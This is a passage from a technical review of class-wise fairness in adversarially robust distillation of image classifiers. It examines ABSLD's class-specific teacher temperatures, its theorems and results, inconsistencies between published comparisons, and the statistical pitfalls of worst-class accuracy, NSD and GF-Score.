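The loss on the other classes also depends on the baseline. TRADES is a stronger starting point than plain adversarial training, with 49.52% on average and 24.5% on its worst class in the CODAT comparison. CODAT gains only 7.8 points over TRADES on the worst class, and the other nine lose an average of at least 4.1 points each. Against the TRADES network of Yue and colleagues, Fair-ARD gains 8.0 points on the worst class, and the minimum loss on the others is 0.8 points. This suggests that a robust teacher can offset much of what the easier classes would otherwise lose.

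## Experiments that change the teacher's labels class by class

Zhao and colleagues changed the teacher's labels instead of reweighting classes or adding images. Their method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation (ABSLD), makes the soft labels more confident for classes on which the student does badly and less confident for classes on which it does well. With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, this raised worst-class accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by one point.

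### Smoothing labels without a teacher

Zhao and colleagues first tried the idea in plain adversarial training with label smoothing, which gives a share of each label's probability, called the smoothing coefficient, to the wrong classes. They trained one network with a coefficient of 0.2 for every class and another with 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones.

Under PGD, ResNet-18's robust accuracy on its two weakest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. (The paper only numbers the classes, but they appear to be cat and deer.) Average robust accuracy hardly changed, at 52.12% with equal smoothing and 52.36% with unequal smoothing. MobileNetV2 showed a similar pattern. The labels alone can therefore shift robustness between classes, at least under PGD.

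A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a share $p$ of some similar-looking attacked images belongs to a hard class and the rest to an easy one. A network that fits the average of their labels gives the hard class a probability of $0.95p+0.039(1-p)$ and the easy class $0.006p+0.65(1-p)$. It therefore chooses the hard class when $p$ is above about 0.39, whereas with equal smoothing $p$ would have to be above 0.5. In this respect, changing the labels is a form of class weighting, since giving the hard class about 1.5 times the weight of the easy one would move the boundary by the same amount.

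If two similar classes both count as hard, as cat and dog might, both get sharper labels and the calculated boundary between them stays at one half. Sharper labels should then protect cats from being mistaken for frogs or horses, but not for dogs.

### The two theorems

Zhao and colleagues support the method with two theorems about a hard and an easy class. They measure the risk $R$ of each class by its average cross-entropy with the true labels. The first theorem compares two sets of soft labels. In set 1, the correct class has the same probability for both classes. In set 2, this probability is somewhat higher for the hard class and somewhat lower for the easy one, but still above 0.5 for both. If the hard class still has the higher risk after training on set 2, then

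$$R^{(1)}_{\text{hard}}-R^{(1)}_{\text{easy}}>R^{(2)}_{\text{hard}}-R^{(2)}_{\text{easy}}.$$

In other words, unequal smoothness narrows the gap in risk.

The proof starts from an untrained network that gives both classes a probability of 0.5. If the label gives the correct class a probability of 0.8, the gradient with respect to the correct logit (the network's probability minus the label's) has a magnitude of 0.3 for either class. The gradient with respect to the weights also depends on how much the logits change with the weights, which can differ between classes.

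The proof then treats all of training as a single gradient step. With equal labels, the easy class ends up with the lower risk, so its weight gradient must have been larger and its logits must respond more strongly. Suppose the responses are 3 for the easy class and 1 for the hard one. Labels of 0.8 for both classes give gradients of 0.9 and 0.3, a difference of 0.6. If the hard class's label rises to 0.9 and the easy class's falls to 0.7, the gradients become 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of only 0.2. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap in risk shrinks too.

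The second theorem applies this to a teacher that predicts the classes correctly. Lowering the teacher's temperature for the hard class sharpens that class's labels and narrows the gap. Raising it for the easy class flattens that class's labels and also narrows the gap.

Several steps in the proof are weaker than a reader would expect of a theorem. A real training run makes more than 100,000 updates, and a difference in gradients at the start need not determine where the network ends up. The proof adds up the sizes of the gradients and ignores their directions, although an update that helps one class can harm the other. The final step, from a smaller difference in gradients to a smaller gap in risk, has no derivation. The premise that the hard class has the higher risk under equal labels comes from linear classifiers.

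More importantly, the theorems are about cross-entropy, not robust accuracy. If a network lowers its probability for the correct class from 0.8 to 0.7 on every car image, its cross-entropy on cars rises from 0.22 to 0.36. This narrows the cross-entropy gap between cars and cats, but the network's predictions don't change, so its robust accuracy on cats doesn't improve.

### Ten classes and a teacher that makes mistakes

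With two classes, making a label sharper can only take probability from the one wrong class. With ten classes, a temperature also changes how the wrong classes share the remaining probability. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes a label of 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for frog to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Dog's share of the wrong-class probability rises from 75% to 90%, so the label shows more clearly which class cats most resemble, but the theorems do not show whether this helps.

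Smoothing has a weaker effect with more classes. In a two-class problem, coefficients of 0.05 and 0.35 would move the boundary as much as a weight of 3 on the hard class. With ten classes, they would match a weight of about 1.5. A ten-class label can also be correct while giving the true class a probability well below 0.5, a case the first theorem excludes.

Lowering the temperature has the opposite of the intended effect when the teacher is wrong, because it pushes the student harder towards the wrong class. Suppose the teacher gives a cat image probabilities of 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for frog. A temperature of 0.5 reduces the probability of cat to 0.20 and raises that of dog to 0.78. Since one temperature applies to all cat images, lowering it helps with those the teacher classifies correctly and does harm with the others.

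Zhao and colleagues reply that the teacher's predictions are more accurate than the student's even on the worst classes, so the theorem should hold in most cases. But the teacher can be more accurate than the student and still be wrong. A stronger defence is that ABSLD shows the teacher only clean training images. The usual CIFAR-10 teacher classifies just 23.3% of cat images correctly under AutoAttack, but it probably gets far more of the clean cats in its own training set right. Its accuracy on those images, which the paper does not report, would show how often the premise fails. The problem would be more serious in a method such as AdaAD, which gives the teacher attacked images.

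### How ABSLD sets its temperatures

ABSLD builds on RSLAD but replaces its single temperature of 1 for the teacher with one temperature per class. The student's temperature stays at 1. For $C$ classes, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C}\left[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x'_k),T^{\tilde\tau_k}(x_k)\right)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x_k),T^{\tau_k}(x_k)\right)\right].$$

Here $x_k$ is a clean image of class $k$, $x'_k$ is its attacked version, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The temperature $\tilde\tau_k$ applies to the labels for attacked images and $\tau_k$ to those for clean ones. (The conference paper has $\tilde\tau_k$ in both places; the later journal version corrects this.) The attack is the same as RSLAD's, except that it uses the adjusted label instead of the original.

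During each pass over the training images, ABSLD records the student's average cross-entropy $R_k$ on every class. After the pass, it updates the temperatures:

$$\tilde\tau_k\leftarrow\tilde\tau_k-\beta\,\frac{R_k-\bar R}{\max_i|R_i-\bar R|},$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean over the classes and $\beta$ is the rate of change, initially 0.1. A class with above-average risk gets a lower temperature and therefore sharper labels.

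Suppose three classes have risks of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and all start at a temperature of 1. The mean risk is 1.4, so the differences from it are 0.6, −0.2 and −0.4. Dividing by the largest, 0.6, gives 1, −0.33 and −0.67. With a rate of 0.1, the new temperatures are about 0.90, 1.03 and 1.07.

Because of this division, the temperature of the class furthest from the mean always changes by the full rate, however small the gap. At a constant rate of 0.1, the temperature of a class that stays furthest above the mean would fall from 1 to the minimum of 0.5 in five passes. The maximum on CIFAR-10 is 5, which makes labels much flatter. If the teacher gives a car image a probability of 0.91 for car and 0.01 for every other class, a temperature of 5 lowers the probability for car to 0.21 and raises each of the others to 0.09.

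An easy class is unlikely to stay at such a temperature. A student that matched the flattened label would have a cross-entropy of about 1.5 on that image, compared with 0.09 for the original label. The measured risk for cars would rise, so the update would lower their temperature again. ABSLD can therefore equalize the risks partly by making the student less confident on easy classes. Zhao and colleagues show that the relative spread of class risks falls sharply during training, but the update is designed to reduce that spread, so only tests of robust accuracy can show whether hard classes benefit.

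Clean and attacked images need separate temperatures because the order of classes by difficulty can differ between the two. In the adversarially trained ResNet-18 measured in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, for example, dogs had a higher clean error than deer but a lower robust error. A shared temperature would suit one ranking better than the other. In an ablation, adjusting only the labels for attacked images improved on RSLAD, and adjusting the labels for both kinds of image worked better.

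### Results for small students

The next table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, worst-class accuracy and NSD. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run by Zhao and colleagues. Some of their results for earlier methods, notably Fair-ARD, differ from those in the original papers.

| Method | ResNet-18: average / worst (%) | NSD | MobileNetV2: average / worst (%) | NSD |
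|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 51.25 / 25.5 | 0.304 | 50.67 / 23.9 | 0.333 |
| Fair-ARD | 47.97 / 25.1 | 0.338 | 46.62 / 27.6 | 0.302 |
| CFA | 50.37 / 26.7 | 0.296 | 50.68 / 23.9 | 0.331 |
| FRL | 46.54 / 28.1 | 0.280 | 43.53 / 28.4 | 0.292 |
| DAFA | 48.05 / 29.0 | 0.297 | 45.41 / 28.0 | 0.310 |
| WAT | 45.97 / 29.5 | 0.276 | 42.73 / 27.3 | 0.276 |
| ABSLD | 50.25 / 31.0 | 0.256 | 48.71 / 30.3 | 0.259 |

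ABSLD has the highest worst-class accuracy and the lowest NSD for both students. It beats WAT on ResNet-18's worst class by only 15 test images, which could be chance. But its average is more than four points higher than WAT's, so it gives up much less robustness elsewhere.

RSLAD is the most informative comparison because ABSLD differs from it only in the temperatures. ABSLD lowers the standard deviation of the class accuracies from 15.6 to 12.9 points on ResNet-18 and from 16.9 to 12.6 on MobileNetV2, so its lower NSD comes from a smaller spread, not a higher mean. The worst class improves while the average falls, so the other nine classes must lose an average of at least 1.7 points each with ResNet-18 and 2.9 with MobileNetV2, the smaller student. Accuracy on clean images barely changes.

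ABSLD compares better with RSLAD under PGD than under AutoAttack. Under PGD, it raises ResNet-18's worst-class accuracy by 8.0 points over RSLAD and its average accuracy by 0.5. Under AutoAttack, worst-class accuracy rises by 5.5 points and the average falls by 1.0. This difference may arise partly because ABSLD flattens the labels of easy classes, and Tian and colleagues found that flat outputs can make PGD less effective. Zhao and colleagues plot the accuracy of each class under PGD, where bird, cat, deer and dog improve over RSLAD, but some of these gains may be smaller under AutoAttack.

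On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the weakest tenth of the classes rises for ResNet-18 from 3.7% with RSLAD to 5.6%, and for MobileNetV2 from 3.3% to 6.7%. Average accuracy falls by 1.1 points for ResNet-18 and 1.8 points for MobileNetV2. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on the weakest tenth rises from 0.9% to 2.3%, or from 9 to 23 of the 1,000 test images in those classes.

Zhao and colleagues set the temperature limits separately for these experiments. They used 0.5 to 5 on CIFAR-10, 0.8 to 3 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and only 0.9 to 1.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. ABSLD adjusts the temperatures automatically, but the user still has to choose the limits.

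### Fixed temperatures and labels without a teacher

To test whether the temperatures need to adapt, Zhao and colleagues fixed them at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones. ResNet-18's average accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 45.34%, and its worst-class accuracy fell to 24.4%, slightly below RSLAD's. Yet its NSD was 0.251, marginally better than adaptive ABSLD's 0.256. The fixed temperatures made accuracy more even across classes mainly by lowering it on the stronger ones, which improves NSD. The test compared adaptation only with the most extreme fixed values, and milder ones might do much better.

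In their June 2025 extension of the paper, Zhao and colleagues also adapted the smoothness of each class's labels without a teacher. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18 trained with ordinary label smoothing had an average accuracy of 47.16% and a worst-class accuracy of 18.0%. Adaptive smoothing lowered the average to 46.09% but raised the worst class to 25.7%. This gain of 7.7 points is larger than the one ABSLD adds to RSLAD, so the benefit does not depend on a teacher. The result also confirms the first smoothing experiment under a stronger attack. Using a teacher still gives a better student, by about four points on average and five on the worst class.

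Worst-class accuracy is not very sensitive to the starting temperature or the initial rate. It was 31.0% with the chosen starting temperature of 1 and 29.8% to 30.9% with other values between 0.5 and 3, though starting at 3 lowered average accuracy by three points. Changing the initial rate from 0.1 to values between 0.05 and 0.5 gave worst-class accuracies of 30.1% to 30.9%.

The extension adds DAFA and WAT to the comparison. This reduces ABSLD's lead over the best earlier method on ResNet-18's worst class from 2.9 to 1.5 points. The extension also tests two changes to the images that are not attacks. With random noise, worst-class accuracy was 54.7% for ABSLD and 49.3% for RSLAD. With altered colour channels, it was 55.4% for ABSLD and 53.6% for RSLAD.

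### Combining labels with weights and larger perturbations

The extension also combines sharper labels, class weights and separate perturbation limits, since all three can act on the same class. The weights follow the same rule as the temperatures but in the opposite direction, so a class with high risk gains weight. They stay between 0.83 and 2.5. The perturbation limit used in training can rise to twice its normal value for a hard class and fall by at most 2% for an easy one.

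| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, average (%) | AutoAttack, worst class (%) | NSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABSLD | 50.25 | 31.0 | 0.256 |
| ABSLD with class weights | 49.96 | 31.8 | 0.241 |
| ABSLD with class weights and perturbation limits | 49.17 | 35.0 | 0.232 |

With the weights, only eight more test images in the worst class are classified correctly. This would make sense if sharper labels already act much like a weight, as the boundary calculation suggests. The larger perturbations add another 3.2 points to that class's accuracy. The full combination protects the worst class nearly 12 points better than the teacher does, but its average accuracy is two points below RSLAD's.

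A direct comparison with class weights alone suggests the opposite, however. Zhao and colleagues trained Fair-RSLAD, which adds Fair-ARD's weights to RSLAD, with the same general settings as ABSLD. Its worst-class accuracy was 25.4%, no better than that of their RSLAD, while ABSLD reached 31.0%. Either changing labels differs from weighting classes in some important way, or these particular weights were too weak or changed in the wrong way during training. Fair-RSLAD derives its weights from PGD step counts, whereas ABSLD uses cross-entropy, so the methods differ in how they measure difficulty as well as in how they correct for it. Weighting RSLAD's loss by cross-entropy, without changing the temperature, would separate these two effects.

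Zhao and colleagues suggest that sharpening and flattening labels also limits overfitting. At two late stages of training, ABSLD had a smaller gap in cross-entropy between training and test images on every class than a method that changes weights or perturbations. But a student trained on flatter labels is less confident, which can shrink this gap even when it misclassifies just as many images. Comparing robust accuracy on training and test images would give better evidence.

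### Sharper labels for images the student cannot learn

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, find that confident labels on images the student cannot learn robustly cause robust overfitting, which seems to conflict with ABSLD. They call a training image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks of that architecture, trained with six methods and ten random seeds each, misclassified it under PGD at their most robust stage. On CIFAR-10, 5,217 of the 50,000 training images were unlearnable for ResNet-18 and 8,979 for MobileNetV2. In their theory, a student that cannot use the relevant features can match a confident label only by memorizing noise in the image, which an attacker can then exploit, while an uncertain label does not push the student to memorize that noise.

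Experiments with two teachers fit this account. One was very confident on the unlearnable images, with an average entropy of 0.06, and the other was uncertain, at 1.88 out of a possible 2.30. Across five distillation methods, students of the confident teacher averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and students of the uncertain teacher averaged 50.6%. ABSLD lowers the temperature for the classes that probably contain the most unlearnable images. If Lee and Chung are right, this should make robust overfitting worse.

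The two findings may be compatible, because ABSLD acts on whole classes and the theory concerns single images. Lee and Chung do not report how many unlearnable images each class has. As a rough guess, if they are distributed like the test errors of an RSLAD student under AutoAttack, of which about 16% are cats, ResNet-18 would have some 850 unlearnable cat images out of 5,000. The true number could be higher, since images that fail in all 60 networks may be more concentrated in hard classes. Even so, sharper labels could help the student on the many cat images it can learn and hurt it on the rest, with a net gain for the class.

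Adjusting the temperature also preserves much of the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose the teacher gives an image 0.25 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.0625 for each of the other eight classes. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.40, 0.40 and 0.025. The entropy falls from 2.08 to 1.47, still far above the confident teacher's 0.06. RSLAD students trained with the usual TRADES-trained teacher show almost no robust overfitting, so that teacher is probably already fairly uncertain on such images. ABSLD might do more damage with a confident teacher.

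The published results do not rule out some harm. ABSLD's average accuracy falls by one point on ResNet-18 and by two on MobileNetV2, which has more unlearnable images. Lee and Chung's theory predicts a change in this direction, but moving robustness from easy to hard classes could lower accuracy as much without any memorization. Zhao and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which hides any decline late in training.

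Another of Lee and Chung's experiments casts doubt on the value of sharpening every label in a hard class. They randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially without a teacher. Its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels, whereas shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images severely lowered it. If a correct label on an unlearnable cat image helps the student no more than a random one, sharpening that label is unlikely to help the student recognize cats.

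An experiment could settle this by splitting the images of each hard class into learnable and unlearnable ones. Lee and Chung found that a single adversarially trained network can approximately identify the unlearnable images. Four students would then train with RSLAD and the same teacher. The first would get sharper labels on all images of hard classes, the second only on the learnable images, and the third only on the unlearnable ones. The fourth would keep the original labels. To control for group size, a fifth student would get sharper labels on randomly chosen images of hard classes, equal in number to the unlearnable ones.

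If Lee and Chung's account applies to hard classes, the second student should protect cats at least as well as the first, and the third should do worse than the fourth late in training. If ABSLD works simply by giving hard classes more influence, sharper labels on either group should help. The test would need several runs per student and AutoAttack results for every class at the best and last checkpoints. Repeating it with a more confident teacher would show whether ABSLD depends on an uncertain teacher.

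## How far the published comparisons can be trusted

Yue and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both tested several of the same methods on a ResNet-18 student, using CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack, but their results rank Fair-ARD and RSLAD in opposite orders by worst-class accuracy. Fair-ARD, which gives hard classes more weight, beats RSLAD by 8.3 points in Yue and colleagues' results but trails it by 0.4 points in Zhao and colleagues' results.

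### The same methods in two papers

The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by worst-class accuracy. The last column is the change in worst-class accuracy between the two papers.

| Method, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Yue and colleagues (%) | Zhao and colleagues (%) | Change in worst class (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 46.13 / 17.4 | 46.44 / 16.8 | −0.6 |
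| TRADES, no teacher | 49.01 / 21.2 | 48.17 / 25.9 | +4.7 |
| RSLAD | 51.18 / 20.9 | 51.25 / 25.5 | +4.6 |
| Fair-ARD | 49.13 / 29.2 | 47.97 / 25.1 | −4.1 |
| Fair-IAD | 49.28 / 25.6 | 49.58 / 25.0 | −0.6 |
| Fair-RSLAD | 51.23 / 25.1 | 50.69 / 25.4 | +0.3 |
| Fair-MTARD | 50.60 / 22.6 | 50.36 / 22.3 | −0.3 |

The average accuracies in the two papers agree to within 1.2 points, but three of the seven worst-class accuracies differ by more than four points. Fair-RSLAD has nearly the same worst-class accuracy in both papers. Its class weights add 4.2 points to RSLAD's worst-class accuracy in Yue and colleagues' results but nothing in Zhao and colleagues', because the unweighted RSLAD already reaches 25.5% there.

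The size of DAFA's gain may also depend on the baseline. *DAFA* reports a gain of more than nine points on the worst class over its baseline. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, DAFA is only 3.1 points above TRADES, although the test settings may differ.

The teacher's weights cannot be the main cause of the disagreement, because the largest change in the table is for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher. Both groups used a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES as the teacher, and its average accuracy under AutoAttack is about half a point higher in Zhao and colleagues' paper. Training length is also an unlikely cause, since both groups say they kept the original settings of earlier methods.

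The choice of checkpoint, the saved state of the network that the researchers test, is a more likely explanation. Zhao and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the highest mean of average and worst-class robustness, and they say this choice is one reason their results differ from those in the original papers. Yue and colleagues' main text gives no rule for choosing a checkpoint. Late in training, worst-class accuracy fluctuates a lot while the average hardly changes, so Zhao and colleagues' rule mostly selects a checkpoint where the worst class does well.

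If worst-class accuracy varies independently around a steady level over 20 late checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of the 20 will be about 2.8 points above that level on average. When researchers choose that checkpoint on the test images, part of the gain is luck that would not recur on new images. Its test accuracy is a fair measure of the checkpoint if they choose it on separate validation images instead. Zhao and colleagues do not say which images they used.

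Other evidence suggests that the stopping rule does not always matter. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) compared two stopping rules for its own method, CFOL-AT, using held-out images. Stopping at the best worst-class accuracy gave similar results to stopping at the best average accuracy. However, CFOL-AT already concentrates on weak classes, so its worst-class accuracy may be steadier than that of TRADES or RSLAD. The paper also includes a baseline that uses class accuracies measured on the test set, which would not be available in practice.

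Checkpoint choice could explain the higher figures for TRADES and RSLAD, but not the lower one for Fair-ARD, because a rule that favours the worst class should have raised it. Tuning could explain the lower figure. Yue and colleagues chose the strength of their class weights using Fair-ARD on ResNet-18, the setting that gave 29.2%. They did not tune it again for MobileNetV2, where Fair-ARD's worst-class accuracy is higher in Zhao and colleagues' paper (27.6%) than in their own (24.0%). This pattern would be expected if tuning had favoured the ResNet-18 result, but ordinary variation between training runs could also produce it.

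Both groups have released code, so researchers could separate these causes by training RSLAD and Fair-ARD several times each and saving every late checkpoint. They could then compare the last checkpoint of each run with the ones that have the highest average accuracy and the highest worst-class accuracy on validation images.

CFA's results do not isolate the effect of its class-specific settings. Yue and colleagues note that CFA also averages the network's weights during training, while FRL and Fair-ARD do not. Averaging can smooth out fluctuations between checkpoints. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024) also uses weight averaging with its own method, and reports the best results under AutoAttack.

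### Inconsistent figures in print

Some published figures are probably mistakes. Zhao and colleagues give Fair-ARD the same average accuracy (50.91%) and worst-class accuracy (29.9%) under PGD for both ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, although the NSDs differ. They also report that CFA's MobileNetV2 scores 48.62% under C&W and 50.68% under AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test. For both scores to be right, the network would have to classify more than 200 images correctly under all four of AutoAttack's attacks but misclassify them under C&W. CFA's AutoAttack results are almost identical to RSLAD's in the same table, so a copying error is plausible.

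BAT also scores higher under AutoAttack than under C&W on both networks (48.18% versus 47.49% on ResNet-18). These rows are therefore a poor basis for ranking BAT or CFA against other methods.

The two versions of Zhao and colleagues' paper also differ on Tiny-ImageNet. The accuracies are the same, but nearly all the NSDs in the 2025 version are exactly double those in the conference version. For RSLAD on clean images, both versions report an average accuracy of 47.95% and an average of 15.6% for the weakest tenth of the classes, but the NSD is 0.194 in the conference version and 0.388 in the 2025 version.

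The lower NSD, 0.194, is impossible because it implies a standard deviation of 9.3 points. If a tenth of the classes average 32.35 points below the mean, the standard deviation must be at least a third of that distance, or 10.8 points. The later NSD, 0.388, implies 18.6 points, so the later figures are the credible ones. Both versions rank the methods in the same order, but a reader who compared the conference figures with another paper's would think these networks were twice as even across classes as they are.

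### What 1,000 test images can show

Even a correctly reported accuracy is only an estimate of the network's accuracy on new images. If $p$ is the reported accuracy and $n$ the number of test images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

| Measurement | Test images | Accuracy (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes | 10,000 | 50 | ±1.0 |
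| CIFAR-10, one class | 1,000 | 25 | ±2.7 |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 100 | 25 | ±8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ten classes together | 1,000 | 4 | ±1.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, one class | 50 | 25 | ±12.0 |

The formula works badly for very low accuracies, and an exact calculation is better. If a student classifies 2 of 100 attacked images of a class correctly, its accuracy on new attacked images of that class could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. A rise from 1% to 2%, which several papers report on CIFAR-100, is therefore not evidence of improvement.

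Two papers report different results for RSLAD on the same images, so the networks or the tests must have differed. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because the margins above describe how far either result might change with a new set of images.

A comparison between two networks on the same images is more precise than these margins suggest. Most images are easy for both networks or hard for both, so they add nothing to the difference. Only the images on which the networks disagree matter. If network A alone classifies $b$ images correctly and network B alone classifies $c$ correctly, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

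$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

ABSLD, which sharpens the teacher's labels for hard classes, scores 31.0% on its worst class, compared with 25.5% for RSLAD. The margin of error on this 5.5-point difference depends on how often the two models are right on the same images. If their results were independent, the 95% margin would be 3.9 points. If instead, out of 1,000 images, ABSLD alone were right on 80 and RSLAD alone on 25, the difference would still be 5.5 points, but the margin would be only 2.0.

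These counts are invented, because the papers report only totals. If the papers listed which images are still classified correctly after each attack, readers could calculate the real margin. They could also check whether both figures refer to the same class. One method's weakest class may be cat and another's deer, in which case the two figures come from different images.

These comparisons also don't show how much results vary between training runs. Yue and colleagues leave out the standard deviations of their CIFAR-10 results because the deviations were too small, and Zhao and colleagues trained each network only once. With one run per method, a difference of one or two points on the worst class could come from the random starting weights alone.

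### The minimum as a statistic

The lowest of several measured accuracies tends to be lower than the lowest true accuracy. For example, if a student's true robust accuracy were exactly 30% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a test with 1,000 images per class would by chance put some classes slightly above 30% and others slightly below. The lowest would average about 27.8%.

The bias is small when one class is far below the others, as the cat class usually is, and larger when several classes are almost equally weak. Methods that even out the classes therefore tend to look slightly less successful than they are. Choosing a checkpoint by its worst-class accuracy on the test images makes a method look more successful than it is. Both biases are hard to measure from published figures.

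On CIFAR-100 the bias is much larger. A student with a true accuracy of 25% on each of the 100 classes would have a measured worst-class accuracy of about 14%. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* also found a CIFAR-100 class with zero robust accuracy after adversarial training. In that case, worst-class accuracy stays at zero until that class improves, whatever happens to the other classes.

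For these reasons, Zhao and colleagues report the average of the weakest tenth of the classes on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* reports the weakest fifth as well as the single worst class. The weakest tenth contains 1,000 test images on either data set, as many as one CIFAR-10 class. For CFA on CIFAR-100, the worst class in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* scores 2%, or two of 100 images, while the weakest tenth in Zhao and colleagues' results scores 4.9%, or 49 of 1,000.

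Some of the gains on CIFAR-100 are easier to believe because they are measured on more images. Compared with RSLAD, ABSLD raises MobileNetV2's accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes from 3.3% to 6.7%, a gain of about 3.5 standard errors even if the results are treated as independent. ResNet-18's gain, from 3.7% to 5.6%, is only about two standard errors.

Researchers use the same images to identify the weakest classes and to measure accuracy on them, which biases the result even when they average over more classes. They could avoid this by using half the images to identify the classes and the other half to measure accuracy.

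### How NSD can mislead

NSD depends on every class, so it is less sensitive than the minimum to an unlucky result in one class. But it divides the standard deviation by the mean, so two quite different networks can have the same NSD. The next table uses Zhao and colleagues' AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation calculated from the NSD and the mean.

| Method | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | NSD | Worst class (%) |
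|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 50.37 | 14.9 | 0.296 | 26.7 |
| DAFA | 48.05 | 14.3 | 0.297 | 29.0 |
| WAT | 45.97 | 12.7 | 0.276 | 29.5 |
| ABSLD | 50.25 | 12.9 | 0.256 | 31.0 |
| ABSLD with fixed temperatures | 45.34 | 11.4 | 0.251 | 24.4 |

CFA and DAFA have almost the same NSD because CFA's higher mean offsets DAFA's smaller spread, even though DAFA's worst class is 2.3 points better. ABSLD also has a lower NSD than WAT only because its mean is higher, since WAT's spread is slightly smaller. Zhao and colleagues defend NSD as a combined measure of fairness and robustness, and rewarding a higher mean is reasonable for that purpose. NSD is misleading only if a reader takes a lower value to mean that the classes are closer together.

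As the last row shows, a network can lower its NSD by getting worse on easy classes. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, RSLAD's student has an NSD of 0.33 and an accuracy above 60% on five classes. If its accuracy on those five fell to 50% and the other five stayed the same, its mean accuracy would drop from 51.2% to 43.0%. Its NSD would also fall, to 0.22, which is better than any method in the table, even though accuracy would not have improved on any class.

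Listing all ten class accuracies would avoid the problem and take little space. For data sets with more classes, the mean, the standard deviation and the accuracy on the weakest tenth of classes give most of the same information.

### GF-Score and evaluation without attacks

Shah and colleagues' GF-Score extends an earlier attack-free measure, the GREAT Score, which gives one number for a whole network. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, both start from

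$$g(x)=\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\left\{p_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}p_j(x),\;0\right\},$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the network's output for class $j$ after a softmax or sigmoid function. If a cat image gets 0.6 for cat and 0.3 for dog, the margin is 0.3 and the score about 0.38. A misclassified image scores zero, and the maximum is about 1.25.

GF-Score averages $g(x)$ over the images of each class. It then reports the lowest class score, the range between the highest and lowest, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes), and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the range. It requires only one pass of each image through the network, so it takes far less computation than AutoAttack.

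Shah and colleagues describe the scores as certified, taking the guarantee from the GREAT Score. According to this guarantee, $g(x)$ is a lower bound on the L2 size of the change needed to alter the network's decision. The L2 size is the square root of the summed squared changes to all colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1. A class score is an average of these bounds, so the guarantee at that score does not hold for every image in the class. For example, a class scores 0.3 if half its images have a bound of 0.6 and the other half have a bound of zero.

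The guarantee would not cover the usual attack in distillation research either. Shifting every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, which is more than the maximum score of 1.25.

Lowering the softmax temperature pushes the score of every correctly classified image towards 1.25, but doesn't change the network's decisions or the true distances to its decision boundary. The formula therefore cannot be a valid lower bound on those distances for every network at every temperature. Shah and colleagues choose the temperature that makes the ranking of networks agree best with the networks' clean accuracy. On ImageNet this temperature is 0.1, which raises the overall score of one ResNet-18 from 0.280 to 0.575. The scores may still rank networks usefully, but it seems safer to treat them as measures of confidence than as proven distances.

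The score ranks networks fairly well. On 17 CIFAR-10 networks, its rank correlation with robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.66 before temperature adjustment and 0.87 afterwards, where 1 is perfect agreement. On ImageNet the adjusted ranking was perfect, but it included only five networks.

Sampling error affects these scores too. With 1,000 images per class, the paper's bound puts every CIFAR-10 class score within 0.069 of its true value, and the range within 0.137, with 95% confidence. The smallest range for any network is 0.111, so the bound cannot rule out that this network's classes are equally robust. The larger ranges, up to 0.435, are clearly too large to be explained by sampling error alone.

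Shah and colleagues found that more robust networks tend to have larger differences between classes. This holds when the differences are measured by the range, but not by the Gini coefficient, which, like NSD, is relative to the mean. Across the five ImageNet networks, the range rises steadily with robust accuracy, from 1.13 to 1.23, while the Gini coefficient falls steadily from 0.45 to 0.30, which indicates greater fairness.

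Shah and colleagues do not describe any of their 22 networks as a distilled student. Several are ResNet-18s, the most common student architecture, so applying the score to students should be easy. A useful study would calculate the score for a teacher and its students and check whether the class scores predict class accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Untested networks, images and attacks

The class-by-class studies of robust distillation use small images and convolutional networks. Even Tiny-ImageNet, which Zhao and colleagues present as their large-scale test, has images of 64 × 64 pixels. None of these studies reports results for full ImageNet, for vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), or for student networks running on a phone or other small device.

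The published comparisons also do not test quantized students, whose weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes a network's outputs slightly, and these changes could matter most for hard classes, where many images lie close to the decision boundary. Researchers could measure the effect without new training by quantizing an existing student and repeating AutoAttack on every class.

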